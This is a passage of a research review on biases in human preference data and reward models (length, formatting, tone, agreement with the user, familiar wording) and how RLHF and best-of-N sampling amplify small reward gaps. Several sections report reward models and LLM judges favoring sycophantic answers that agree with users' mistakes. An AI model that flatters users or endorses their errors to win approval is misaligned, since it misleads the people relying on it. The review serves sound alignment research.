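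The raw association with length can be much larger. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that sometimes asks users to choose between replies from their current model and another model. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other wins 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer wins 67%. Users can also call both responses good or both bad, which probably accounts for the remaining 13%. Assuming that left or right placement has no effect, the longer response wins 67 comparisons for every 20 it loses, a gap of 1.21 in log-odds. Spread evenly, this is 0.12 for every 200 tokens, so a three-point shift corresponds to roughly a paragraph of extra text.

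These win rates don't account for which models wrote the responses. Scale AI also fits a regression with style features, but reports only the resulting changes in rank and score, not the style coefficients. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both tend to write long answers, and controlling for length moved Pro from 1st to 4th and Flash from 5th to 10th.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found a larger effect of formatting than LMSYS did, with some of their data coming from the same website. They looked for the most common differences between paired responses rather than choosing features in advance. For each pair, they trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the difference between the responses' numerical representations with about four of 32 learned features. A language model then described each feature in words. They estimated each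 feature's effect on raters' choices while holding the difference in word count constant.

They report how much the predicted win rate changes between pairs in which a response has less of a feature than the other response and pairs in which it has more. For headings, lists and bold text on Chatbot Arena, the change is 19 percentage points, roughly from 40.5% to 59.5%. The shift from an even split is about half of that, and the reward gap is about 0.38. By comparison, the LMSYS coefficients imply that a lead of one standard deviation in all three kinds of formatting raises the win rate to only 51.8%.

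Two differences between the analyses could explain much of this disagreement. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, where raters have more reason to ignore presentation. They also didn't give each chatbot its own coefficient, so if better chatbots use more formatting, some of the effect of their quality is counted as an effect of formatting.

But formatting can matter a lot even when differences in quality between models can't explain the effect. The Community Alignment dataset contains sets of four answers that a single model wrote to express different values. Writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 48 points, equivalent to a shift of about 24 points from an even split. However, bullet points may have suited the requests.

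### Tone and waiting time

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the Chatbot Arena regression to emojis and tone. They used a language model to sort each chatbot's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. In the raw votes, very positive responses beat positive ones 55% of the time and neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive responses beat neutral ones 59% of the time. The log-odds nearly add up, as Bradley-Terry scores should. The gaps between very positive and positive (0.20) and between positive and neutral (0.35) sum to 0.55, close to the 0.56 measured directly between very positive and neutral.

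The regression coefficients are much smaller. With length and formatting included, they are 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, a difference of 0.054. Without length and formatting, the difference is 0.088, so about two fifths of the apparent effect of tone comes from very positive responses being longer or more heavily formatted. The post doesn't explain how the tone variables were scaled, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.56 from the raw votes. The length coefficient is 0.238, almost the same as in 2024, and the emoji coefficient is practically zero (−0.004).

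Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke. If so, those users were voting for chatbots that did as they were asked, which isn't a bias toward rudeness.

Scale AI found that users were more likely to choose responses that took longer to load, even after controlling for length and formatting in the same regression. It hypothesizes that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but slower models may also give better answers in ways that the regression misses. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which works through a problem before answering, fell from 2nd to 7th in the ranking.

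### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which Bai and colleagues collected. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature was +1 if the first response had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if neither did. The researchers used logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from all 23 features.

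A single feature changed the probability of choosing a response by up to about six percentage points, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favored truthful responses, other things being equal. The regression behind these estimates predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

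The method probably makes the effects look smaller than they are. Sharma and colleagues assumed in advance that most coefficients were close to zero, using a Laplace prior with a scale of 0.01. This prior pulls each coefficient toward zero with a constant force of 1/0.01, or 100. If a feature differs in a share s of n nearly even pairs and is unrelated to the other features, the prior lowers its coefficient by about

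100 / (n s / 4).

With 15,000 pairs, this is 0.05 for a feature that differs in half the pairs and 0.27 for one that differs in a tenth of them. A three-point bias on a fairly rare feature would therefore almost vanish. The researchers chose the prior's scale using held-out pairs, so it should help predict choices overall, but it may not be good for measuring small biases.

Agreement isn't always a fault, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that raters' preference for validation depends on context. It used a language model to score how far each response agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The table shows how often the chosen response scored higher or lower than the rejected one; the rest were ties.

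| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Chosen response agrees less | Win rate of the more agreeable response, ignoring ties | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 58.8% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 58.9% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% | 0.10 |

The effect in Community Alignment is close to the one in the three-point example. About 9,900 of its pairs had unequal scores, so the gap of 0.10 would be five standard errors from zero if the pairs were independent. Each choice among four responses produces three pairs, though, and if those three were perfectly correlated, the gap would still be nearly three standard errors.

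The preference for responses that agree with the user depends on whether the user was right, but the effect differs across datasets. The paper measures this preference as the share of pairs in which the chosen response agrees more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agrees less. For valid factual claims, the difference was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data, 14.2 on Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3 points, respectively.

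The Chatbot Arena figure of 23.4 is the clearest sign in these data of a preference for unwarranted agreement. It may be higher than in Anthropic's data because Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, while Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena also usually compares responses from different models, so a stronger model may have won for other reasons. The margin rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones on Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data.

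People can also choose a false answer because it persuades them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers compared two replies, one that corrected the misconception and explained the error and one that endorsed it. To make the endorsement persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and used a reward model to select the best.

Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. When they chose wrongly, it was probably because they couldn't tell which answer was true. Flattery can't explain these mistakes, because the judges had not expressed the misconception themselves.

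### Familiar wording

People may also prefer text that reads the way they expect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They point to psychological research suggesting that people like familiar things more and find easily processed text more believable. To measure the bias, they write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = true quality + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise,

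where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a language model without preference training gives to the response. If α is positive, raters prefer more predictable text when quality is the same.

The researchers formed 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses individually for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from one language model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so the result doesn't depend on a single model's probabilities.

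If α is on the log-odds scale, a reward gap of 0.12 requires a difference of about 0.21 in log-probability per token, which would make the average token in the more predictable response about 23% more probable. But the estimate of α comes from ratings of single responses, so it may be in rating points, and it doesn't give the share of raters who would choose the more predictable response. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the equation uses the log-probability of the whole response, so putting 0.57 directly into the equation would greatly exaggerate the bias for a long response.

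Matching answers on correctness rules out correctness as an explanation, but the answers can still differ in clarity, completeness and relevance. Clearer answers may also be more predictable. If they are, α reflects some real difference in quality as well as any preference for familiar wording.

### Preferences that change with the setting

Raters may reward a feature in one dataset and penalize it in another. Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets and found that flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favor an informal tone, while in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, a dislike of informality is the largest of the effects compared across datasets. A definitive answer raises the predicted win rate by 8 points on Reddit, but asserting definitive opinions lowers it by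 8 points in PRISM.

Several of the other effects are about as large. In Anthropic's data, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question produces a swing of 7 points. Informal language produces the same swing on Reddit, and recommending less well-known options produces a 7-point swing in the other direction in Community Alignment. The shift from an even split is about half the swing, so each of these is a bias, or a legitimate preference, of three and a half to four points.

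Preferences also vary between individual raters. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues let the weight on each feature differ by annotator. Annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The weights on this feature had a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, nearly twice that of any other feature. Under the model's assumption that the weights are normally distributed, their average must be about −0.38, so the differences between annotators are about as large as the average preference.

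None of these studies tests Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strained raters, which has still not been tested directly. Differences between raters are not evidence for it, because people can have stable but different tastes. A direct test would have to follow the same raters over time, record their condition, and give them comparable pairs when they are strained and when they are not.

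### Is the feature the cause?

Longer responses may win partly because the extra text is useful, or because something else makes an answer both longer and better. LMSYS gives the example of answering a reasoning question with a step-by-step explanation. Either explanation would raise the length coefficient even if people had no bias toward length.

A modest correlation between length and quality could produce the Chatbot Arena coefficient even if raters didn't care about length. Suppose the quality differences that the regression misses have a standard deviation of 1.3 in log-odds, in line with the rater agreement rates at OpenAI and Anthropic. A correlation of about 0.25 between these differences and the difference in length would then give length a coefficient of about 0.25, and about half that correlation would produce a gap of 0.12. If longer answers instead contain more padding or mistakes,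 the coefficient understates how much raters like length itself.

The studies rule out different alternatives.

| Study | Effect | What the comparison holds constant | What else could explain the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS | 0.25 for one standard deviation of length | Average strength of each chatbot, formatting | Useful detail in the longer answer |
| Scale AI, raw win rates | 1.21 for 2,000 tokens | Only the prompt and conversation | Better models writing more |
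| Sharma and colleagues | Up to 0.24 for one feature | The other features GPT-4 labeled | Quality that the labels miss |
| Movva and colleagues | 0.38 for formatting on Chatbot Arena | Length | Better models using more formatting |
| *From Preference Data to Personalization* | 0.10 to 0.36 for agreement | Only the prompt and conversation | Agreement being correct, or a better model |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | 0.57 or 0.65 per unit of log-probability per token | Correctness rating | Clarity and completeness |

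Some of these designs include matching or random choice, but none randomizes the feature itself. Scale AI selects the opposing model partly at random, which helps make the comparison between models fair but can't separate a model's style from its knowledge, because every response reflects both. Zhang, Yu and colleagues matched responses on correctness. Sharma and colleagues wrote true and false replies for their experiment, but the replies differed in more than whether they agreed with the user, because the researchers used a reward model to select appealing false replies and didn't select the true ones this way.

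Loading time would be the easiest feature to randomize. A chat application could delay one of two responses at random without changing the text. If users still chose the slower response more often, the delay would have to be the cause. Length is harder to test, because adding text without adding information may also make an answer worse.

Even a proven causal effect isn't necessarily a bias, because users may have good reason to want a longer answer to a complicated question, a numbered list for a set of instructions, a warm reply when they are upset, or agreement when they are right. A preference for slower replies seems more likely to be a bias, since it is hard to see why anyone would want a slow reply for its own sake.

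In Community Alignment, responses that emphasize sustainability have a predicted win rate 34 points lower than those that don't. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators are hostile to environmental concerns, since 75% describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. They concluded from the examples that sustainability had little to do with what the users asked. The annotators were probably right to reject those responses, and a bias would arise only if a reward model also penalized sustainability on prompts where it matters.

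On Chatbot Arena, a refusal lowers the predicted win rate by 31 points. Voters may well have wanted the responses they chose, but many of those responses contained unsafe material, so a developer could still have good reason not to reward them.

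## Do trained reward models reproduce these biases?

Reward models usually learn the direction of a bias in their training data. When reward models and people judge the same pairs of responses, the models favor long and technical responses more than people do, lists about as much, and flattering responses no more. It is harder to tell how large the learned reward gaps are, because most studies report only how often the response with a feature wins.

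### What a reward-model win rate measures

The usual test takes pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as the same answer with and without bold text. The reward-model win rate is the share of pairs in which the model scores the response with the feature higher, by any margin. If bold text adds 0.01 to the score in every pair, its win rate is 100%, although raters with a preference that weak would choose the bold version only 50.25% of the time.

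A rater's choice includes random error and a reward model's score does not, so a rise from 53% of rater choices to 90% of reward-model wins is not by itself evidence that the gap grew. For example, a feature could add 0.12 to the score on average, with an effect that varies from pair to pair in a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of the effect across pairs | Reward-model win rate | Average predicted choice probability |
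| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 58% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 53% |

The win rate can also miss real growth, since doubling every gap leaves it unchanged.

The mean gap is a better measure, but majority votes and added margins stretch the scale, so gaps from different reward models may not be comparable. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt makes them comparable and shows how much the feature matters when an optimizer chooses among those responses. Shapira and colleagues standardize scores within each prompt this way to compare gap sizes across prompts.

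A third option is to check calibration by converting each reward gap into a predicted choice probability and comparing the average with the share of people who made that choice. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, do this for whole chatbots. They had five reward models score answers from GPT-4o-mini and from a small Gemma model that its developers had tuned on preference data. For four of the reward models, the average predicted win rate differed by at least 25 percentage points from the rate implied by the chatbots' Chatbot Arena ratings. For the fifth, it differed by at least 8. Zhu and colleagues picked this pair because reward models seemed to overrate the Gemma model, so the errors are larger than typical. Arena voters also judged answers to different prompts from those used to test the reward models.

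### A few hundred consistent pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang and colleagues added a formatting bias to training data. They began with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and removed the formats they wanted to test. To make biased pairs, they took responses with bold text or lists, paired each with a copy stripped of that formatting, and always labeled the formatted version as better. They mixed some of these pairs into the base data and trained a reward model on the mixture, starting from Llama-3-8B-it. They tested it on 200 new pairs per format, again identical except for the formatting.

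| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | Bold win rate | List win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists | 1,500 | 83.0% | 80.0% |

Each row except the last covers one experiment on bold text and a separate one on lists. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points near 50% and 2.3 points at 88%. The rise from 57.5% to 61.0% could therefore be chance, but the rise to 88.0% is too large to be. When the researchers added both biases together, the reward model learned both, and neither win rate differed clearly from its value when that bias was added alone.

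In the experiment, a small amount of data was enough to create a bias because the data were perfectly consistent. In the 0.70% experiment, each training step used 128 pairs, including fewer than one added bold pair on average. Suppose instead that all 71,600 base pairs had differed in bold text and raters had chosen bold 53% of the time, a three-point shift. Bold would have won about 4,300 more comparisons than it lost, nearly nine times the surplus in the experiment. But it would also have lost about 34,000 comparisons, and those losses would have kept the reward gap at 0.12. Bold never lost in the pairs added in the experiment, so those pairs put no finite limit on the gap.

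The result is therefore better evidence about raters who always break ties in favor of formatting than about raters who lean slightly toward it. The 88% win rate also does not show how large the reward gap became.

In Zhang and colleagues' survey of existing reward models, the shift in preference is closer to a few points. One of the models, FsfairX, is a Bradley-Terry model trained on a public collection of 700,000 pairs. The table compares how common three features were in those pairs with the model's win rates on 200 matched pairs per feature.

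| Feature | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses | Reward-model win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative phrases, such as "Sure" | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |

The first row implies that when only one response in a training pair had a link, that response was chosen at least 53% of the time. The share would be higher if links often appeared in both responses, since those pairs count equally for chosen and rejected responses. The reward model scored the version with the link higher in 64.5% of the test pairs. A mean gap of 0.12 would produce that win rate if the effect of a link varied across pairs with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so training need not have enlarged the bias.

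Exclamation marks are harder to explain this way. If no training pair had them in both responses, raters chose the response with them 49.2% of the time, a gap of only −0.03. Responses with exclamation marks would lose 71.5% of the test pairs only if that gap were almost the same in every pair. More likely, many training pairs had exclamation marks in both responses, which would hide a stronger dislike, or the reward model associated them with something else that raters disliked.

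### Agreement with mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues also measured how reward models score agreement with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's earlier answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher mean score. This share was similar for all three models, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

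On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the corrections scored higher on average, so these reward models did not favor agreement in general.

A higher score for agreement doesn't prove that the reward model is biased toward it, because the model may not have learned the relevant facts. An unbiased model that had learned none of them would score agreement higher on about half the prompts. A share of 30–40% could come from an unbiased model that has learned some of the facts, or from a moderately biased one that has learned more of them.

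A small bias would account for few of the prompts on which the mean gap favors agreement. Suppose the mean gap has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and favors agreement on 35% of them. Subtracting a bias of 0.12 from every gap would lower that share only to about 31%.

Style could also have affected the scores. The researchers gave the language model different instructions for the two kinds of response, and they note that reward models may have scored the agreeing ones higher because of their encouraging tone. They did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts also contained no mistake, such as one in which the user asks the chatbot for its favorite color and suggests blue.

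In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) distinguished a reward model's bias toward agreeing with the user from errors it makes without knowing the user's opinion. They first asked questions without a user's opinion and kept only the questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user and scored the answers again.

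| Reward model | Favors the user's answer when it is wrong | Favors the user's answer when it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

If the user's suggestion had no effect, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. Skywork-Llama-8B led RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, yet it favored the user's wrong answer on 31% of questions it had previously got right. Some of this may be general sensitivity to wording, because the model also stopped favoring the right answer on 11% of questions when the user suggested that answer. Such sensitivity can't explain much of the result for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which favored the user's wrong answer 58% of the time but almost never stopped favoring a right answer that the user had suggested.

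This is stronger evidence of a preference for agreement than the 30–40% figure. But Fein and colleagues did not give the same task to people, so we can't tell from their results whether reward models prefer agreement more strongly than raters do.

### Reward models and people on the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison for five features. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to increase one feature, then rewrite the result to reduce it, so both versions in a pair were rewrites. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection, scored the same pairs.

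| Feature | People favor the version with more of it | Reward models favor the version with more of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |
| Lists and other structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | As often or less often |

The reward models favored the version with more padding, jargon or vagueness more often than people did. For jargon, they still scored that version higher in slightly under half the pairs, so a reward model can penalize a feature on average but do so less than people do.

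Comparing a reward model's pick with a human majority is fairer than comparing it with single votes, because taking a majority also removes some random error. If every pair were alike, a majority for the longer version in 33.7% of pairs would mean that individuals chose it about 39% of the time. For jargon, the individual rate would be about 29%.

The paper also reports that the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average, but this figure is less informative than the overall shares. In the length pairs, an average of 71.9% of the votes went to the majority's choice. Random votes between two responses would give 75%, or somewhat less with ties allowed. People therefore agreed little about which length pairs were exceptions, and no reward model could have predicted those majority choices well.

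The training data help explain some of the differences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list or similar structure, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.64. With a gap that size, the structured version would win most matched pairs, and people in the test also usually picked it. The 89.5% win rate is therefore not evidence that training enlarged the preference.

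In the training sample, the response with jargon was chosen 54.4% of the time, a gap of 0.18, but the test raters rejected jargon when the rest of the answer stayed the same. A plausible explanation is that jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary responses, so the reward models learned to score jargon itself higher. If so, the models differ from human preferences because jargon and expertise occur together, not because training amplified a slight preference for jargon.

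That explanation fits length less well. Length correlated with the labels about as strongly in the training sample as in the human test, yet the reward models gave higher scores to longer versions and the people did not prefer them. The longer rewrites may have included other things that reward models score highly, or the preference may come from the models that the reward models were built from.

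The two sycophancy tests measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Bharadwaj and colleagues made responses more agreeable in tone, mostly to users who had expressed an opinion. Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model favors an answer that is factually wrong. A reward model could give no extra reward for compliments and still favor an answer that agrees with a user's mistake.

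Language models used as raters may have stronger biases than either people or reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the pairs. The models chose the more sycophantic response roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Written instructions don't necessarily remove this preference from the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of a Gemma model that followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight.

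Some tests can compare reward models with one another but not with human voters. For example, *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that had learned exactly how much voters like length would still make mistakes on these pairs, because they exclude every case in which the longer response won. A low score shows that a reward model relies on length or formatting, but not that it relies on them more than voters do.

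### When developers overcorrect

Developers who are aware of a bias can end up creating the opposite one. Fein and colleagues tested this with grade-school math problems. They paired an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, then with a padded correct one of about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

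DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, showed the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It did no better than chance when the solutions were about equally long, but it usually picked the correct solution when that solution was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded, and they sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

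A model that penalizes length in one setting may not penalize it in others. On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and score was still 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Part of that correlation may exist because longer responses were better. Because the sign of the length effect can change with the task, an average over many tasks may hide large effects in individual tasks.

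All five reward models were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models also scored confident wrong answers higher than wrong answers that expressed doubt, the reverse of what a developer would want. This only partly matches Movva and colleagues' human data, in which the effect of a definitive answer depended on the setting. Fein and colleagues tested mainly knowledge and reasoning questions, where confidence is probably more welcome.

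### What the base model contributes

The base language model from which developers build a reward model may already have preferences. The three Skywork models provide a partial test, because they share a training procedure but have different base models. When the user was wrong, the two 8-billion-parameter models favored the user's answer 24% and 31% of the time, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model did so 43% of the time. Fein and colleagues also had the reward models choose a low, medium or high confidence label for each answer. The correlation between the chosen label and correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 0.07 for the smallest model.

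The base model therefore matters even when the training data are the same. But the comparison can't measure its whole contribution, because a bias shared by all three base models would not appear as a difference between them.

Zhang and colleagues' baseline reward model favored bold text in 57.5% of test pairs, although no training pair contained any. This is about two standard errors above 50%, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The preference could come from Llama-3-8B-it, which already used bold text and lists heavily. But that model had also been trained on preferences, so its habits did not necessarily come from pretraining.

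Reward models may also favor the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probability each of ten language models assigned to a response than the others did, then correlated this difference with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and for each reward model some reached 0.2 to 0.4. By their rough estimate, style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 4–16% in the strongest cases. Some of this sensitivity could come from the base model, but it could also come from training data that the same families of language models wrote.

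### Planting a known shift

None of these experiments sets a choice probability a few points away from 50% and then measures the gap a reward model learns from it. Zhang and colleagues' method could do this if a researcher labeled the bold version as better in 53% of the added pairs instead of all of them. If the reward model fitted that rate exactly, the mean gap on new matched pairs would be 0.12.

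If the experiment added only 500 pairs, the standard error from the labels alone would be about 0.09, nearly as large as the expected gap. About 10,000 pairs would be enough to measure the gap precisely. The researcher would also have to train a reward model on pairs labeled 50–50 to measure any preference for bold text that comes from the base model.

After subtracting that baseline, a gap clearly above 0.12 would show that training itself enlarges a slight preference. A smaller gap would suggest that the network had not fully fitted the labels. Repeating the experiment with bold winning 60%, 80% and 100% of the added pairs would show where the learned gap starts to differ from the log-odds.

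## How does a small reward gap change what the trained model writes?

A reward gap has no effect on users until developers use the reward to train the policy. If half of the reference policy's responses contain a list and lists add 0.12 to the reward, training could raise that share to 53% or to over 90%, depending on how strongly developers optimize for the reward and how much the responses differ in other ways.

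### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers usually want a policy π that earns a high average reward without moving far from the reference policy. For each prompt, they maximize

average reward under π − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. The KL penalty λ sets the cost of this divergence, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization. The best policy is

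π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this as r(y) = λ ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + λ ln Z and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

λ ln Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence in it is zero when π equals π*.

Suppose a feature adds Δr to the reward, and the rest of the reward has the same distribution in the reference policy's responses with and without the feature. When we sum π* over each group of responses, the rest of the reward contributes the same factor to both sums, so it cancels in their ratio. Training therefore multiplies the odds that a response has the feature by e^(Δr/λ). The table applies this rule to a gap of 0.12.

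| λ | Odds multiplied by | Feature starts at 50% | Starts at 10% | Starts at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.82 | 65% | 17% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 77% | 27% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 55% | 10% |

With λ = 1, a policy that started at 50% writes the feature exactly as often as raters chose it, which is 53% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the odds of 53 to 47 are raised to the tenth power, so the policy writes the feature about 77% of the time. Raters would favor a response that strongly only if it had ten such features.

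Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that optimization could amplify the preferences of strained raters. With λ = 0.05, even the gap of 0.04 in one of their illustrations would raise the share of responses with a given feature from 50% to 69%.

The same rule applies to quality. If 70% of raters recognize that one response is better, the reward gap is 0.85, and training with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 4,900. Optimization enlarges every preference in the reward, so a policy can become better and more biased at the same time.

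### Why λ has to be read against the scale of the rewards

Only the ratio r/λ affects the policy, so the effect of a value such as λ = 0.1 depends on the scale of the rewards. If majority voting doubles every reward gap, the policy changes as much as if the developer had halved λ.

Suppose that, apart from the feature, the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Multiplying this distribution by e^(r/λ) gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean that is higher by s²/λ. The divergence between the two is

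K = s² / (2λ²).

With s = 1 and λ = 0.1, the average reward rises by ten standard deviations and the divergence is 50 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), so a typical response from the trained policy is about e^50 times as probable as under the reference policy. A long response can accumulate that much change over several hundred tokens, but there is no reason to expect the normal distribution to hold ten standard deviations from the mean.

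Training may also stop well before it reaches the best policy. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues trained one policy for a single pass through the data with an initial KL coefficient of 0.01. If their rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy would have a KL divergence of 5,000 nats from the reference policy, and such a short run would be very unlikely to get that far.

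It is therefore more informative to ask how much a feature spreads for a given amount of divergence. Solving the formula above for λ shows that the odds of the feature grow by a factor of

e^(Δr √(2K) / s),

where K counts only the divergence due to the rest of the reward. With K = 5 nats and s = 1, a gap of 0.12 raises the feature from 50% to 59%. If the responses are more alike in other respects, so that s is only 0.2, the same divergence raises it to 87%.

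### Choosing the best of N responses

A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the reference policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

Suppose again that half of the responses have a feature worth 0.12 and that the rest of the reward is normal with standard deviation s. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The odds that a response at that height has the feature are about e^(1.77 × 0.12/s). With s = 1, the selected response has the feature about 55% of the time. The table gives the results for other values, calculated from the distribution of the highest draw.

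| N | Divergence (nats) | Share with the feature, s = 1 | Share with the feature, s = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.6 | 53% | 65% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 55% | 75% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 57% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 60% | 88% |

The divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N when no two responses tie. For s = 1, the KL-penalty formula gives almost the same shares at these divergences (56% at 1.8 nats and 60% at 5.9 nats), so the two methods amplify a small gap about equally.

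The effect of a reward gap depends on its size relative to the other differences among the candidates. If the responses don't differ in any other way, a gap of 0.001 has the same effect as a larger one. The developer keeps a response without the feature only when all N lack it, so even with N = 4 the share of kept responses with the feature rises from 50% to 94%.

Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues gives an exact rule for any distribution of rewards. Let U be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of that response by N × U^(N − 1). With N = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The theorem's formula for the change in a feature's share is

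change = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1)),

where g is 1 for responses with the feature and 0 for the others, and the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. Because U depends only on the order of the rewards, inflating all the gaps by the same factor doesn't affect best-of-N, although it would affect training with a fixed λ.

### When the feature is tied to other things

In practice, features are rarely independent of everything else in the reward. Shapira and colleagues, who write β for 1/λ, prove a version of the KL rule that doesn't assume independence. According to their Theorem 1, the share of responses with a feature changes by

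Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / Z.

The feature becomes more common if it tends to occur in responses with a high e^(r/λ), whatever the reason. For a feature that the reference policy writes with probability p, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m_1 − m_0) / Z,

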